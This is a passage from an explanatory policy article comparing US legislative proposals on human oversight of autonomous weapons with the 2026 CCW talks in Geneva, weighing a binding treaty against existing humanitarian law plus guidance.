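| Human role | Supervision by operators, with "ultimate human responsibility" | "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses |
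| Stopping the weapon | A means of intervention or termination, and a fail-safe that allows manual control | Identified people responsible for ending the use of force |
| Checking targets | Records of the data and logic behind target selection | For five years, a second source that AI alone did not produce |
| Senior review | Puts the existing process into law | Leaves the Directive in place |

Neither proposal requires a person to approve every shot. Because H.R. 9729 uses the word "or", oversight may be enough, which would allow a human on the loop. Americans for Responsible Innovation separately proposes a five-second minimum, which is stricter for the weapons it covers.

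The Senate draft's requirement for a means of termination is the most relevant to a weapon that goes wrong. Its value would depend on whether the means of termination still works when the main radio fails, so when the Pentagon implements the law, it could require a separate receiver and an automatic response to a lost link.

H.R. 9729's rule on a second source would be stronger if that source had to use a different sensor. As it stands, a person who looks at the same drone video that the software used might count as the second source.

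The bill also would not have changed the American friendly-fire cases, because it exempts missile defences and other systems that intercept incoming weapons. That exemption seems to cover Patriot and the Gettysburg's missiles. An automatic one-second check for friendly aircraft would be worth requiring even for exempt systems.

The Senate draft's incident repository, which would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, might have helped more. Near misses are especially useful because they are usually more common than deaths. Suppose a fault causes one wrongful attack and 20 near misses in every 1,000 missions. After 100 missions, there is only about a 10% chance that it has caused a wrongful attack, but an 87% chance that it has caused at least one near miss. Crews could learn of the fault before it killed anyone, as long as they reported near misses and somebody passed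 on the warning quickly.

In 2003, a Patriot radar locked on to a friendly F-16 eight days before another battery killed Lieutenant White. A same-day message to every battery about the lock-on might have helped him, but a database that analysts update twice a year would have been too slow. Reports from other ships with the same identification faults could also have warned the Gettysburg's crew.

The House passed its own version of the defence act on 22 July, including a programme to report and fix AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, with Democrats objecting to the cost and to military action against Iran. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, began the process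 on 3 December for a Senate vote on a combined bill that may include the defence act. Negotiators had not agreed on a final text, so the rules on autonomous weapons may not survive. Incident reporting seems to have the best chance, because both versions include some form of it.

H.R. 9729 does not appear to have become law either. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

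### The talks in Geneva

The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. At the previous review conference, in 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, but few states supported it.

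In September 2026 the convention's expert group reached consensus on "elements" of a possible instrument. The experts did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Campaigners saw the elements as a basis for negotiations. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

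The Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker outcome, which gives the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that a binding protocol is still possible. Anews reports that she called the result a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026.

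Some delegations objected to using the word "negotiate" in the experts' mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A mandate to negotiate would have committed states to bargaining over a text to adopt, whereas the agreed mandate lets the experts write a complete text and leave the decision about its status to the next meeting.

The United States opposed binding rules at the conference. In 2023, it and several allies submitted draft articles that proposed banning weapons nobody could use lawfully and listed precautions for the rest, such as limits on time and area. These proposals are closer to what treaty supporters want than the American vote suggests.

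**Russia** has argued in its papers to the expert group that existing humanitarian law is enough. At the conference, Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'*.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama were among the states seeking a treaty, and before the conference they formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time.

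The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said it "regrets" that states did not agree to negotiate a binding instrument. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

The figure of about 100 countries is separate from the vote in October 2026, when 163 states supported a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The committee decides by majority, and its members include many states outside the CCW, among them at least 35 of the 163. A state can also vote for negotiations without supporting every demand for a binding text. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that 60 governments changed their minds within a month.

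### A binding treaty or existing law with guidance

Opponents of a treaty can point out that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. If the account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, the order to attack a petrol station was probably unlawful under these rules. A government that ignored them might well ignore a new treaty too.

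The best argument for guidance over a ban is that nobody could easily check whether states were obeying a ban. Whether a drone selects its own targets can depend entirely on its software, which its owner can change in minutes. Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton argue in Small Wars Journal that international limits need verification and consequences for cheating, and that "Unilateral restraint is not arms control." A country that obeyed an unverifiable ban could put its own troops at a disadvantage. Guidance is also easier to update than a ban when the technology changes.

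Supporters say the main problem is that existing law does not specify how much control a person must have over a weapon. It requires feasible precautions, but not a radio link, a limit on how long the weapon may search, or an operator who can stop it. Two honest commanders could therefore disagree about whether they may send a drone without a link into a city. A treaty could settle this beforehand and narrow the responsibility gap. If it required a link and a drone without one killed civilians, a prosecutor might only have to show that the commander knowingly launched it without the link, which is much easier than proving what the commander knew about the risk of a miss.

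Some rules of this kind would also be easier to verify than a ban on certain software. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia reportedly found no antennas on the drones. If a rule had required a radio link, the missing antennas would have been physical evidence of a violation. A force could still get around such a rule by fitting a radio that nobody uses.

A treaty's content matters at least as much as whether it is binding. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone if the drone was aiming at a propane tank. The ICRC's proposed duty to allow timely intervention would have covered it, because nobody could call the drone off. A binding treaty with only the ban might therefore have protected the people beside that wall less than non-binding guidance that included the duty, if Russia had chosen to follow it. Nothing suggests that Russia would have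 followed any such guidance.

Treaties are harder to abandon than guidance, but states do leave them. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the treaty against anti-personnel mines in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. They had to announce their withdrawal publicly and wait six months. The Pentagon can change its Directive without a public announcement or a waiting period.

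Binding rules seem worthwhile if they focus on what outsiders can check, such as communication links, time limits and records. Details that change quickly, such as display design, are better left to guidance. Rules and guidance can be used together, though Human Rights Watch warned in 2021 that voluntary measures would pave the way for widespread use of these weapons.

If the CCW talks fail again, states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No single country could then block it, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, at least at first. The treaty could still affect them if many of the countries that buy their weapons joined, because manufacturers would have a reason to build weapons that met its rules. The expert group has until late 2028, so the states that want a treaty have time to agree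 on a text before they decide whether to leave the CCW process.
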